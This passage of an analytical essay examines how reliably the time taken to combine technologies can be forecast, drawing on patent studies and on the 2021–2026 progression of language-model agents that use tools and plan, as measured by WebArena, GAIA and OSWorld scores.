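A list on which 14 percent of the pairs will combine is still seven times better than picking pairs at random. Such a list could help evaluators decide what to test next if each test takes few resources. It would be a poor basis for stopping the development of a model or restricting access to it, because about six in seven of the listed pairs will not combine.

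### Forecasts from patents

Patents are closer to working technology than abstracts are, since examiners assign patents' technology codes according to what is new in an invention. *Uncovering multi-technology convergence patterns with hypergraphs* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sorted US patents from 1984 to 2018 into 634 technology categories and five-year periods. A program learned from earlier periods to predict which combinations of two or more technologies would be new in a later one.

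To keep the popularity of individual technologies from determining the results, the study counted a combination only if it appeared more often than one would expect from how common its parts were. The combination also had to be among the most frequent 10 percent, which excluded rare technologies that had been paired once by chance. The study therefore predicts when a combination becomes established, and the first patent to pair two technologies would usually not count. The take-off lag studies cover the time between that first patent and the combination becoming established.

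The program measured how closely technologies were related, based on the wording of patents and on how often the same patents cited both technologies, and how valuable their past patents had been. Technologies with similar descriptions were more likely to combine, and citation patterns predicted new combinations better than past combinations did. With all this information, the AUC exceeded 0.90, as did the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises what share of alarms are right as the threshold changes.

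That second number comes from a test in which real combinations were common, so it doesn't show that the problem of false alarms is solved. For each real new combination, Huang and colleagues created three false ones by keeping half of its technologies and replacing the others at random, so a quarter of the test cases were real. Outside the test, 634 categories allow more than 42 million pairs and sets of three, but only 1,978 combinations that were absent in 2009–2013 appeared in 2014–2018. That is fewer than 1 in 20,000, even before counting larger sets.

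If a method catches 80 percent of real combinations and raises false alarms for 5 percent of the others, 84 percent of its alarms are right when there are three false cases for every real one. If only 1 case in 20,000 is real, fewer than 1 alarm in 1,000 is right. Actual performance would probably be better, because many of the 42 million candidates are absurd and easier to reject than false cases that share half their technologies with a real one. But a test with three false cases per real one still can't show how many alarms would be right in practice.

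The study also found that chemistry's share of the technologies in new combinations fell from about 21 to 8 percent, while the share of the patent section that contains computing rose from about 22 to 31 percent. New combinations increasingly joined technologies whose patents describe quite different things. The average established combination grew from 2.2 technologies to 3.1, so a forecaster who checks only pairs would miss a growing part of what inventors do. Including larger sets would leave the forecaster with far more candidates to check.

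Gu, Chen and Wu (2026), in *A novel three-step approach to forecast firm-specific technology convergence opportunity*, narrowed the task to a single company's opportunities. They combined citation data, network measurements and patent text to find promising pairs of technologies, using several techniques to cope with the rarity of real combinations. They then used a language model, DeepSeek R1, to evaluate more specific opportunities on criteria such as novelty, growth and the feasibility of combining the technologies. They applied the method to Sanhua, a Chinese maker of car parts, to examine its prospects in robotics and in cooling systems for energy storage.

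A language model that can read technical descriptions might help with new components, which network methods handle badly. Gu and colleagues point out that new technologies may have few or no connections to others, which leaves their text as the main source of information. They report that the model's judgements agreed well with theoretical calculations. This agreement makes the judgements more credible, but a forecaster needs to know whether companies later made the combinations that the model favoured. Testing this requires combinations made after the model's training data ends, since the data may otherwise contain the answer.

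### Starting from a short list

Forecasters who worry about a particular danger can start with a harmful task, such as breaking into a company's network, list the components it requires, and ask whether anyone has a reason to combine them. This reduces millions of possible pairs to perhaps a few dozen. Developers should also be more likely to make the pairs that remain, because people put effort into systems they want.

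If 30 percent of the combinations on a short list were going to be made, a method that flagged 79 percent of those and 10 percent of the rest would be correct in 77 percent of its flags. But the published AUC scores do not show that any method could do this, because they come from large collections in which many pairs were easy to dismiss, whereas the components on a short list would all be prominent and obviously related.

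Information about demand may be more useful here than the structure of a network. Gu and colleagues' review separates combinations that customers ask for, such as the many functions of a smartphone, from those that become possible when different industries start to rely on the same techniques. AI agents fit both categories, since people's requests to Operator were a sign of demand and language models gave developers a common way to connect separate tools. A combination that has a clear use and parts that are easy to connect is a good candidate, even if those parts have never appeared in the same abstract.

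For hacking, forecasters therefore have less work to do on the second premise than the number of possible pairs suggests. Criminals want a hacking system for attacks, and security companies want one to find flaws before criminals do. Forecasters can reasonably assume that someone will try to build one and concentrate on when. A short list doesn't help with a dangerous combination that nobody has thought of, and Fleming's results suggest that outcomes vary most for unfamiliar combinations.

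## How long new combinations took in the patent record

A forecaster who can assume that someone will try a combination still needs to know how long that will take, and whether such waits vary as little as the third premise requires. Patents are the largest set of dated combinations for checking this.

A combination in the patent record goes through three intervals:

1. The pairing wait runs from the time when both technologies exist to the first patent that uses them together.
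2. The take-off lag runs from that patent to the point where the pairing has reached 10 percent of its eventual re-use in later patents.
3. The growth phase runs from take-off to half of eventual re-use.

The forecast requires an estimate of the pairing wait, which most closely matches the time between the last component's arrival and a joint demonstration. No study appears to have estimated its typical length. Researchers have measured the take-off lag and the growth phase in detail, but both begin only after an inventor has combined the technologies.

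### The wait for a first pairing

To measure how long components were available before they were first combined, a researcher needs a date for each component. Patent classes are an unreliable source for these dates because patents can be reclassified. *Can knowledge reclassification accelerate technological innovation?* (2025) reports that more recent patents are more likely to be reclassified, so the starting dates of the newest components may be the most likely to change.

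Caviggioli (2016), in *Technology fusion*, studied what makes two fields combine sooner, using first pairings in patents filed at the European Patent Office between 1991 and 2007. He used duration models, which estimate how different factors change the chance of an event after a given wait. Fields were more likely to merge when their patents often cited each other, when they had a wide technological scope, and when companies collaborated. Complex technologies were less likely to merge. A forecaster could use these results to rank pairs by how soon they might combine, but would still need to estimate how many years each pair would take.

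*Evolution of biomedical innovation quantified via billions of distinct article-level MeSH keyword combinations* (2022) tracked the standard subject terms that describe medical papers. Years with many new terms did not reliably have many new combinations, which may mean that biomedical researchers take a long time to combine a new concept with others. The study did not estimate the delay.

Fenoaltea, Santoro and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models*, found signs of new technology combinations long before they first appeared in a patent. They trained a language model on patent abstracts, with classification codes added to its vocabulary as if they were words, and used it to measure how similar the contexts of two technologies were. For pairs that first shared a patent in 2023, the contexts were on average already more similar than those of random pairs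 in 2006, the earliest year in the comparison, and they kept converging until 2023.

The sample consists of slow combinations, so it does not show that technologies usually take 17 years to be combined. The model could score every pair in 2006, and all were still uncombined in 2022, so each took at least 17 years. Faster combinations are missing because their technologies were combined before 2023 or did not yet exist in 2006.

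The similarity scores were also better at predicting which technologies would be combined than when this would happen. Scores based on patents from 2006 to 2010 predicted which pairs would be combined in 2011–2015 with an AUC of about 0.94, and the method did equally well or slightly better on later periods. But a high score gives little indication of whether two technologies will be combined in two years or ten.

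*Suspense and Surprise in the Book of Technology* (Kwon, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to measuring directly how long new combinations took. The researchers sorted US patents from 1840 to 2015 into 438 broad classes, which allow 95,703 pairs. Inventors had combined 63,696 of these pairs by 2015. For each year, a simple model predicted which uncombined pairs inventors would combine next, based on how many patents each class had and how similar the contexts were in which inventors used the two classes. The researchers then counted the years from the first prediction of a pair to its actual combination, an interval they call suspense.

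The model had predicted 53,533 of the pairings, or 84 percent, at least once before they happened. In 9,131 of those cases, the pair had risen above the model's threshold and then fallen below it before joining. Surprise pairings were more likely to involve cutting-edge technologies such as nanotechnology and artificial intelligence, which is discouraging for forecasting AI. The suspense interval also differs from the pairing wait because it starts when a pair first looks likely to join, which can be long after both technologies exist.

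### Counting the pairs that are still waiting

At any given time, about 20,000 of Kwon and colleagues' pairs had been predicted by the model but not yet made. Pairs still unmade when observation ends are called censored. A study that averages only the time taken by pairs that were made leaves them out, which makes integration look faster than it is.

The remedy is to count the time that unjoined pairs have spent waiting. Suppose, as an invented example, that a forecaster follows nine pairs of components. Developers integrate six of them after waits that add up to 9 years. The other three are still separate after two years each, which adds another 6 years of waiting. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a combination is made, given that it has not been made yet. The forecaster estimates it by dividing the number of integrations by the total waiting time:

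6 / (9 + 6) = 0.4 per year

If the rate stays constant, a pair that is still separate has a chance of 1 − *e*^(−0.4), or 33 percent, of being integrated within a year, and the expected wait is 2.5 years. A forecaster who left out the three pairs that are still separate would get a rate of 6/9 = 0.67 per year, a chance of 49 percent and an expected wait of 1.5 years.

To forecast several years ahead, the forecaster multiplies together the probabilities that a pair stays separate in each year. *Duration models*, a textbook chapter, gives a version of this rule in which the hazard rate can vary between periods. At a constant hazard rate of 33 percent a year, about 30 percent of pairs would still be separate after three years (0.67 × 0.67 × 0.67). In practice the rate probably changes. Developers tend to finish the easy combinations early, so a pair that has waited ten years is likely to be difficult.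 A new tool that makes components easier to connect could raise the rate for all the remaining pairs.

The same arithmetic gives a rough rate for Kwon and colleagues' data. If about 20,000 predicted pairs were uncombined at any given time from 1840 to 2015, the total over those 175 years was 3.5 million pair-years. Inventors made 53,533 of the predicted pairings in that time, so the hazard rate was about 0.015 per year, or roughly a 1.5 percent chance that a given pair would be combined in any one year. At a constant rate, half of the pairs would still be uncombined after 45 years.

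This average covers very different cases, and many of the pairs probably had no pressing use. Two AI tools that customers want in one product should combine much sooner. But someone can correctly predict that two technologies will eventually combine without being able to predict when.

### From first pairing to take-off

Veugelers, Pezzoni and Visentin (2019) made the most detailed measurements in *How Fast Is This Novel Technology Going to Be a Hit?*, based on patents filed at the European Patent Office from 1985 to 2015. They identified the first patent to carry each new pair of technology codes, using records from 1978 to 1984 to exclude older pairs. They then counted the later patents that carried the same pair over the next 20 years. They studied only pairs that first appeared by 1996, so that each had a full 20 years of data.

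Re-use usually starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off as inventors exhaust the possible applications or move on to something better. The researchers described each pairing with an S-shaped curve:

*N*(*t*) = *C* / (1 + *e*^(−(*t* − *M*)/*α*))

Here *N*(*t*) is the total number of patents that have reused the pairing after *t* years. *C* is the ceiling this total approaches, *M* is the number of years until it reaches half the ceiling, and a larger *α* means a more gradual rise. Setting *N*(*t*) to a tenth of *C* and solving for *t* gives a take-off lag of *M* − *α* ln 9, or about *M* − 2.2*α*. The growth phase lasts from then until year *M*, or about 2.2*α* years.

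One example is the "onco-mouse", a laboratory mouse that Harvard researchers created in the mid-1980s by putting cancer-related genes into a mouse egg. Its patent was the first to combine the patent classification code for genetic engineering with the one for introducing material into animals. Other inventors later used this combination to make animals with other diseases, including a diabetic mouse. After 20 years, 220 patents had reused the combination, although only six cited the original patent.

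The fitted curve for this pairing has a ceiling of 267.38 patents, a midpoint of 15.49 years and an *α* of 3.45. The take-off lag is therefore 15.49 − 2.2 × 3.45, or about 7.9 years. The formula also gives the expected number of patents at other times, such as about 45 after 10 years and 263 after 30. Both methods existed before the mouse, but the curve begins with the patent, so it leaves out the time when someone could have combined them but nobody had.

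| Interval | Onco-mouse | Average of 10,782 pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Both technologies exist → first pairing | not measured | not measured |
| First pairing → take-off | 7.9 years | 5.9 years |
| Take-off → half of eventual re-use | 7.6 years | 6.5 years |

Across the 10,782 pairings in the sample, the take-off lag averaged 5.91 years with a standard deviation of 3.13, and the midpoint came after 12.45 years on average. Some pairings took off immediately, and the slowest took 16.8 years. If the lags follow a normal curve, about one pairing in six takes off within three years, and about one in ten takes more than ten years. An agency could make some use of this range when planning a budget, but it is too wide to be much help in deciding which year to have a safeguard ready.

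The S-curve fits well. For pairings that first appeared in 1985, the researchers fitted curves to 20 years of data and compared the projections with the following ten years. The projections accounted for about 93 percent of the variation in the number of patents. In a study for the European Commission, Gkotsis and Vezzani also found that most technologies spread along similar curves, which they used to estimate when a technology would mature. But a forecast that requires 20 years of data comes too late to give early warning.

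#### What take-off measures

The number of patents a pairing needs to take off depends on how popular it eventually becomes. The median pairing has a ceiling of about 38 patents, so it takes off with its fourth, while the onco-mouse pairing needed 27. Nobody can recognise take-off with confidence when it happens, because the ceiling is only known long afterwards.

It is also a poor measure of how reliably the components work together. Inventors may file many patents on a combination that still works badly, or only a few on one that works well. A dangerous capability could cause harm as soon as one system has it, even if no one copies that system.

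Patents that share a pairing of codes do seem to be related. Veugelers and colleagues found that their titles were more similar in topic than the titles of patents grouped at random. Comparison with random groups is a weak test, so it rules out meaningless pairings but doesn't show that every re-use builds on the same idea.

#### The pairings left out

The sample includes only pairings that were re-used at least 20 times within 20 years, a cutoff chosen to give a reliable curve. Of 191,400 new pairings, 10,782 (5.6 percent) met it. A pairing that went unused for its first 15 years would rarely be re-used 20 times in the remaining five. The cutoff therefore excludes many slow starters along with the failures, and the average lag of 5.91 years is probably too short even for pairings that eventually succeed.

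Veugelers and colleagues tested for this kind of bias with a statistical correction based on all 191,400 pairings, and their main results barely changed. But those results concern which characteristics go with a longer or shorter lag, so 5.91 years still can't be taken as an average for new pairings in general.

#### Why some pairings took off sooner

Pairings of dissimilar technologies took off 14.4 months later than pairings of similar ones, whose codes begin with the same three characters. The researchers suggest that inventors find it harder to judge an unfamiliar match and may need to bring together people from different fields. Dissimilar pairings also ended up with about nine more patents each.

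This difference depends on the method. Similar pairings took off sooner than the others only when the comparison adjusted for the technology classes involved. Using the actual patent counts instead of the fitted curves shrank the gap to about nine and a half months.

Other characteristics mattered less. The lag was about a month longer if the components had 50 percent more references to scientific and other non-patent literature, although these pairings then grew faster and reached their midpoint sooner. The lag was about a month shorter if inventors had used the components 50 percent more often in the preceding years. *How fast is this novel technology going to be a hit?* (2022), the version in the journal *Research Policy*, covers the same 10,782 pairings and reports the same pattern, in which pairings of dissimilar, science-based components took off more slowly but had more impact than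 pairings of similar, familiar ones.

This counts against the third premise, because the combinations that matter most also tend to be slower and therefore further from the average. The full model, which also includes the inventors, applicants, year and technology class, explains 24 percent of the variation in take-off lag. A forecaster who knew all of these characteristics would reduce the standard deviation only from 3.13 years to about 2.7.

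### Predicting the curve from a pairing's first year

Yousef, Ye and Cheng (2026), in *Learning and Predicting Patent Technology Reuse Trajectories from Emergence-Time Signals*, tried to predict the shape of the whole curve instead of a single lag. They collected 201,710 new pairings from US patents granted or published between 2002 and 2022, again with at least 20 re-uses each. A neural network compressed each curve into a few numbers, and a clustering program sorted the results into three types:

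- In 69 percent of pairings, re-use kept growing and took 13.4 years on average to reach half of its final total.
- In 28 percent, it levelled off earlier and reached half after 6.9 years.
- In 3 percent, it levelled off almost immediately and reached half after 2.7 years.

The researchers then trained a program to predict the type from seven facts available in a pairing's first year, such as how many patents its components already had and how varied the first inventions were. Its AUC averaged 0.914 across the three types. This looks like strong evidence that a pairing's future can be predicted early.

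However, much of the score came from the year in which a pairing appeared. A program given only that year scored 0.874 and assigned slightly more pairings to the correct type (86.9 percent against 86.8).

The year a pairing appeared is so informative partly because the data end in 2022, which censors the records of newer pairings. Only the 34 percent of pairings that appeared by 2003 have a full 20-year record. The curve of a pairing from 2017 has to go flat after five years because the data include no later patents. Nearly 80 percent of the pairings that levelled off almost immediately had appeared in 2013 or later.

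To remove this effect, Yousef and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 179,459 pairings that had appeared by 2012, using only the first ten years of each curve. Predictions from the seven facts now had an AUC of 0.661, and predictions from the year alone had an AUC of 0.621. Most of the drop from 0.914 came from the shorter period, because ten-year curves fall into less distinct types. When they kept the ten-year period and added the incomplete recent curves back in, the AUC rose only to 0.690. They conclude that the year's influence mainly reflects real changes in what inventors were patenting.

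There may be another explanation. The patent record they used starts in 2002, so they had to assume that every pairing in that year's patents was new. Some must have been much older, and an established pairing could well grow differently from a new one. Veugelers and colleagues reduced this problem by checking seven earlier years.

For a forecaster, 0.661 is a more cautious guide than 0.914. Even if a forecaster predicted the type perfectly, the range of possible dates would be wide. The method also applies only to pairings that already exist and will later be re-used at least 20 times.

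### Differences between fields

Waits might be more predictable within a single field. Veugelers and colleagues' results offer some support for this, because adding technology classes to their model raised the share of variation it explained from 10 to 24 percent. Field therefore explained more than the characteristics of the components, inventors and applicants together, though most of the variation remained unexplained.

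The age of the knowledge that inventors draw on is another clue to how long new combinations took. Ke, Teng and Min (2021), in *Relying on recent and temporally dispersed science predicts breakthrough inventions*, examined 3.7 million US patents granted between 1976 and 2009. These patents tended to cite scientific papers that were older than the earlier patents they cited, which suggests that ideas take longer to pass from science into technology than from one invention to another. Érdi and colleagues mention a similar delay between scientific discoveries and their application in solar cells. Neither result measures how long two components existed before someone first combined them, since a patent that cites a ten-year-old paper may not be the first to use it.

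Patents that cited more recent papers were also more likely to be among the most heavily cited in their field. Important inventions may therefore use newer components than average ones, so a forecast based on average waits could come too late for them. Kwon and colleagues, however, found that the longer their model had predicted a pairing before it appeared, the more likely the pairing was to become highly cited. Both findings can be true, because a long-predicted pairing may still need a recent discovery to work.

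New combinations may spread faster in computing, but the evidence is hard to interpret. Yousef and colleagues grouped pairings by their first-year characteristics, and one small group combined heavily patented technologies, mostly from computing and electronics. Inventors re-used this group's pairings quickly at first, and then the re-use curves flattened. But about two thirds of the pairings had appeared in 2013 or later, so at least part of the flattening comes from the end of the data.

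### What patents miss

Many combinations never enter the patent record. As Érdi and colleagues note, some technical advances cannot be patented, and inventors do not patent all of those that can. A company may prefer to keep a method secret. Software developers can publish their code or add a feature to a product, and thousands of people may then use the combination without anyone patenting it.

If the first people to combine two technologies keep it secret, patents date the pairing too late. The pairing wait then looks longer than it was, and the take-off lag may look shorter because the idea has already had time to spread. Patents can also date a working combination too early, because inventors may apply for one before they have built a useful version.

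Delays in the patent system add to the uncertainty. Youn and colleagues date a patent by the year of application, while Kwon and colleagues use the year of issue, which is often two or more years later. The delay largely cancels out if a researcher dates both the components and the pairing in the same way, but not if the dates come from different kinds of records. Suppose a component first appears in a research paper in 2020, an inventor applies in 2021 for a patent that combines it with something else, and the patent office grants the patent in 2024. The wait is one year by application date and four by issue date. In a field where products change every few months, that three-year difference could be larger than the lag a forecaster is trying to measure.

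## Tool use and planning in language models, 2021 to 2026

AI researchers often publish their results within months, and their papers have exact dates, so a forecaster can measure waits that would be too short to see in patent records. Tool use and planning are a good test of the fourth premise, that AI follows the same pattern as other technologies, because researchers published nearly every stage of the work.

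### From a browsing model to agents

In December 2021, OpenAI researchers taught GPT-3 to look things up on the web (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021, *WebGPT*). They gave the model a text-only browser with a few commands, such as searching, clicking a link, scrolling and quoting a passage, and trained it on about 6,000 examples of people using the same browser. They trained a second model to predict which answers people preferred, and used it to pick the best of 64 attempts. People preferred the selected answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56 percent of the time.

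The WebGPT researchers started with Microsoft's Bing, which already found documents, and GPT-3, which already wrote well. "Instead of trying to improve these ingredients," they wrote, "we focus on combining them." But WebGPT didn't write out a plan. At each step it received only a summary of its progress and chose the next command.

A month later, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that a large model will work through a problem in written steps if its prompt contains a few worked examples. Given eight such examples, Google's PaLM model set a new record on a test of math word problems. The method was a simple way to get a language model to do something like the planning that agents need.

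Researchers soon connected such models to other systems. In April 2022, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, used a language model to direct a kitchen robot. Their system, SayCan, chose each step by multiplying two probabilities:

score of a skill = P(the skill is a useful next step) × P(the robot can do it now)

SayCan chose a robot's next action by multiplying two probabilities. A language model estimated how likely the action was to be a useful next step, and a program trained on the robot's own attempts estimated how likely the robot was to succeed at it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone asks for an apple and none is in view. The language model might give "pick up the apple" 0.6 and "find an apple" 0.3. If the robot's chances of success are 0.1 and 0.9, the scores are 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot looks for an apple. It repeats the calculation after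 each action until "done" gets the highest score. In tests on 101 tasks, taking the robot's abilities into account nearly doubled performance.

In May 2022, *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues) proposed a general design in which language models work alongside separate modules for knowledge and reasoning. ReAct followed in October.

### How the ReAct loop works

An ordinary agent chooses from a fixed set of actions, *A*. Yao and colleagues enlarged this set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the set of all texts the model can write. A text from *L*, called a thought, changes nothing in the outside world, but the scaffold adds it to what the model reads before its next step. The model can therefore write down a plan, follow it and revise it.

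For questions about Wikipedia, the model had three actions. "Search" returned the first five sentences of a page, "lookup" returned the next sentence containing a given phrase, and "finish" submitted an answer. Here is an invented example, in which the question is when the architect of the Sydney Opera House was born:

| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need to find the architect, then the year of birth. | search[Sydney Opera House] | The page names Jørn Utzon as the architect. |
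| 2 | Now I need Utzon's year of birth. | search[Jørn Utzon] | The page gives his birth year as 1918. |
| 3 | That answers the question. | finish[1918] | None |

The researchers did this without retraining the model, by putting six worked examples in the prompt for one test and three for another. The model then continued in the same format. The loop depended heavily on good search results, and searches that returned nothing useful caused 23 percent of the failures the researchers examined on the harder question test.

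ReAct did better on tasks that required more action. In a text game about household chores, its success rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of earlier systems trained on thousands of examples. On a simulated shopping site, it was 10 points higher.

It is less clear that the thoughts caused these gains. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) varied the prompts in the household game and found that success depended on how closely the worked examples resembled the task, rather than on interleaving thoughts with actions. Small changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, could make the model fail. If this is right, the model may have been adapting a plan that a person had written. ReAct still counts as a joint demonstration, but its scores are weaker evidence of planning than they appear.

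In February 2023, *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu et al., 2023) presented a model trained to decide when to call a calculator, a search engine or another tool, and what input to give it. The next month, OpenAI announced plugins that connected ChatGPT to outside services, and a developer released Auto-GPT, a scaffold that ran GPT-4 in a loop to pursue a goal set by the user. In April 2025, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, which it had trained to call tools while reasoning.

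By 2026 companies were selling agents for long professional tasks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored higher than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on OSWorld 2.0, a test of work on a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task, down from about 75.

### Scores on tasks that need both abilities

The early demonstrations used different tasks, so they are hard to compare with later agents. Two tests from 2023 provide a more consistent record.

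*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested agents on 812 tasks using working copies of a shop, a forum, a site for software projects and a system for managing web content. It scored agents on whether they achieved the intended result, regardless of the steps they took. In one task, the agent had to find Pittsburgh's art museums on Wikipedia, locate them on a map, work out an efficient route and add it to a file in a software project. The best agent, which used GPT-4, completed 14.41 percent of the tasks, compared with 78.24 percent for people.

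*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 questions that are easy to understand but tedious to answer. One asks how many people enrolled in a particular clinical trial, according to a government website. Harder ones may require an agent to identify a person in a photograph, find a list of their colleagues and compare the colleagues' careers. People answered 92 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 15 percent for GPT-4 with plugins.

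Even the 15 percent involved human help, because the researchers had to choose suitable plugins for each question. Auto-GPT, the best-known system that combined tools and planning, chose its own tools. *Eliza* (2025) includes a table that gives Auto-GPT an average of 5 percent eight months after its release, compared with 4 percent for GPT-4, the model it ran on, without tools. On the middle level of difficulty, Auto-GPT scored below GPT-4 alone.

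Scores then rose quickly. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that a specialised business agent reached 61.7 percent on WebArena about eighteen months after the first results. On GAIA, *Long Term Memory* (2024) took first place on the test questions in October 2024, with 40.53 percent. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, scored 64.2 percent on a public set of 165 GAIA questions. In *Agent Behavior as Code* (2026), a more recent agent scored 76.4 percent on the same set.

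Newer tests have partly replaced these two. *WebArena-Pro* (2026) covers more kinds of websites and allows agents at most 50 steps per task. Agents using GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 tied for the best result, at 62.3 percent. OSWorld-Verified has 369 desktop computer tasks involving files, spreadsheets and other programs. Humans score 72.4 percent, according to gentic.news. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0 percent in August 2026 and the best system at 90.2 percent.

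| Test | Early score | Later score | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 14.4% (July 2023) | 61.7% (around the start of 2025) | 78.2% |
| GAIA | 15% (November 2023) | 76.4% (October 2026) | 92% |
| OSWorld-Verified | not compared here | 90.2% (August 2026) | 72.4% |
| WebArena-Pro | 62.3% (November 2026) | none yet | not compared here |

Scores from different years are not perfectly comparable. *WebATLAS* (2025) notes that many of the original WebArena tasks are impossible, which helps explain the low human score. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) uses a corrected version with audited tasks and answers, so its results should not be compared with those from 2023. The answers to GAIA's public questions are also online, so an agent might find them or a model might be trained on them.

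### How long integration took

To calculate the lags, we need the limiting date *T*, when the last component appeared. WebGPT showed tool use in December 2021 and chain-of-thought prompting showed step-by-step reasoning in January 2022, so *T* is January 2022.

The lag to a joint demonstration of tool use and planning is three months if we count SayCan, in which a language model uses a robot's skills. If we require the model to use software tools instead, ReAct is the better end point and the lag is nine months.

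The lag before reliable integration depends on what score counts as reliable. Nobody set a threshold in 2022, so any choice involves some hindsight, but completing half of the tasks is a simple one. WebArena agents passed that threshold by about early 2025, and GAIA agents passed it at around the same time. The best GAIA system listed in *Eliza* in January 2025 scored 49.33 percent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out the following month. By this measure, the lag was about three years on both tests.

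The human score is a stricter mark. Agents had passed it on OSWorld-Verified by August 2026, so the lag was at most four years and seven months. It may have been a few months shorter, since a reader commenting on the AI Futures blog quoted a chatbot as saying that GPT-5.4 had reached 75.0 percent by March 2026, but that is weak evidence for a date. On GAIA, the agent that scored 76.4 percent was still well short of the human score of 92 percent in October 2026, so for agents like it the lag is censored, meaning that only a lower bound is known.

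Whether a model counts as having integrated its components can depend on the scoring rule, even when the test and pass mark stay the same. Steel.dev lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9 percent on OSWorld 2.0 when partly completed tasks earn credit, and at 41.7 percent when only fully completed tasks count. With a pass mark of 50 percent, the same run would pass only if partial credit were allowed. Anthropic had modified some of the tasks and the grading. For a dangerous capability, the stricter rule is not necessarily the right one, because an attacker who gets an AI system to do most of the work may be able to finish the rest.

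A single percentage also reveals little about an agent's consistency. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) ran one company's agent on GAIA's 53 easiest questions four times and got 44, 43, 43 and 43 right. Even between the two runs that agreed most, five questions switched between right and wrong. Such switches would matter to someone who relies on the agent for one particular task.

### What happened during the three years

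Better models probably account for most of the improvement on GAIA since 2023, when GPT-4 with hand-picked plugins scored 15 percent. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* estimates that recent models with basic tools would score about 60 percent, and that the company's planner and other scaffolding add about 15 points. Better models would then account for about 45 of the 60 points gained. This calculation is rough, because the 60 percent is an estimate and the 2023 test used a different setup.

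Scaffolds made a bigger difference in programming. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a simple scaffold with two command shells and a file editor, and the model solved about 33 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software. The best public scaffold for the same model solved 62.2 percent. That scaffold probably benefited from more computing time and instructions written for this kind of task, as well as a better interface. Even basic interfaces were unreliable in 2023, when Mialon and colleagues couldn't use a fixed set of plugins for their GAIA test because plugins kept changing or disappearing.

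Training helped models use the loop without close guidance. When Yao and colleagues prompted smaller versions of PaLM, ReAct performed worst of the four methods they compared. After training on 3,000 successful examples, it performed best, and a trained 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on a 62-billion-parameter model. These results showed in October 2022 that training could close much of the gap. OpenAI did not release reasoning models trained to use tools in this way until 2025.

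Error recovery may have been the most important missing ability. Zhou and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 did badly on WebArena because it didn't explore enough or recover from failures. ReAct agents had a similar problem when they kept repeating the same step. By 2026 the agent in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* revised its plan on about 38 percent of GAIA tasks, mostly because a source had failed.

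Planning further ahead made little difference in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026), which compared an agent that chose one step at a time with an agent that wrote a complete plan first. The step-by-step agent completed 38.41 percent of WebArena tasks, and the planning agent completed 36.29 percent. Their recovery rates were 0.31 and 0.36, in the same order.

This suggests that "tool use plus planning" was an incomplete list of components. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven abilities that agent tests can require, and GAIA requires ten of them. Besides planning and tool calling, they include error recovery, checking one's own work, combining information from long texts and understanding images. If one of these became good enough only in 2024, then integration took about a year or less, and most of the three-year lag was a wait for a component that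 the forecaster had not listed.

### How definitions change the lag

Around 1970, long before language models existed, the Stanford Research Institute's robot Shakey could plan a sequence of actions, such as moving through rooms and pushing boxes, and then carry it out. If a forecaster dates both planning and action from Shakey and measures the time until a language model combined them in ReAct, the lag is about 52 years.

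That figure is misleading because the list leaves out a capable language model, which was the part that took decades to arrive. The components and the whole have to refer to the same kind of system. Even then, a reasonable forecaster could choose any of several lags:

| What counts as integration | Start | End | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint demonstration in a language model, with parts dated from Shakey | about 1970 | October 2022 | about 52 years |
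| Joint demonstration with a robot | January 2022 | April 2022 | 3 months |
| Joint demonstration with software tools | January 2022 | October 2022 | 9 months |
| Half of WebArena or GAIA tasks | January 2022 | about the start of 2025 | about 3 years |
| Human score on OSWorld-Verified | January 2022 | by August 2026 | at most 4 years and 7 months |

The lag could even be negative. WebGPT had to choose a series of searches and links that led to an answer, which is arguably planning. If so, the joint demonstration came in December 2021, a month before chain-of-thought prompting, the supposed last component. Chain-of-thought prompting would then have improved the combination without being a necessary part of it.

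The case gives only limited support to the fourth premise. Researchers combined the components within months, partly because they only had to write a prompt, but there is no patent figure for how long it typically takes for components to be combined, so the speed can't be compared. Reaching a 50 percent score took three years, which is shorter than the average take-off lag of 5.9 years for patents, but take-off does not measure reliability.

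### What a forecaster could have said in early 2022

By the end of January 2022, tool use and step-by-step reasoning had both just appeared in language models, and the two methods used similar models and plain text. A forecaster tracking these components could reasonably, and correctly, have predicted that someone would soon combine them.

Predicting when the combination would work well was much harder, because there were few earlier cases with language models to learn from. Without a better guide, the forecaster might have borrowed the take-off lag from the patent averages, which were already public. That would have given a central estimate of late 2027, with a one-standard-deviation range from late 2024 to early 2031. Agents reached 50 percent on WebArena and GAIA near the early end of that range. The forecast would have been correct in a sense, but a range of more than six years would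 have been of little use to a government.

The forecaster would also have been tempted to react too early. By spring 2023 anyone could run Auto-GPT, which had tools, a memory and a goal. A checklist of components would have been complete almost two years before agents could do half of the tasks.

#### A forecast from August 2021

*What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) is a real forecast to compare with this one. It describes how AI might develop in each year from 2022 to 2026. Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, published it four months before WebGPT. He wrote it as a story, working out each year from the one before, and expected the real world to diverge from the story quickly.

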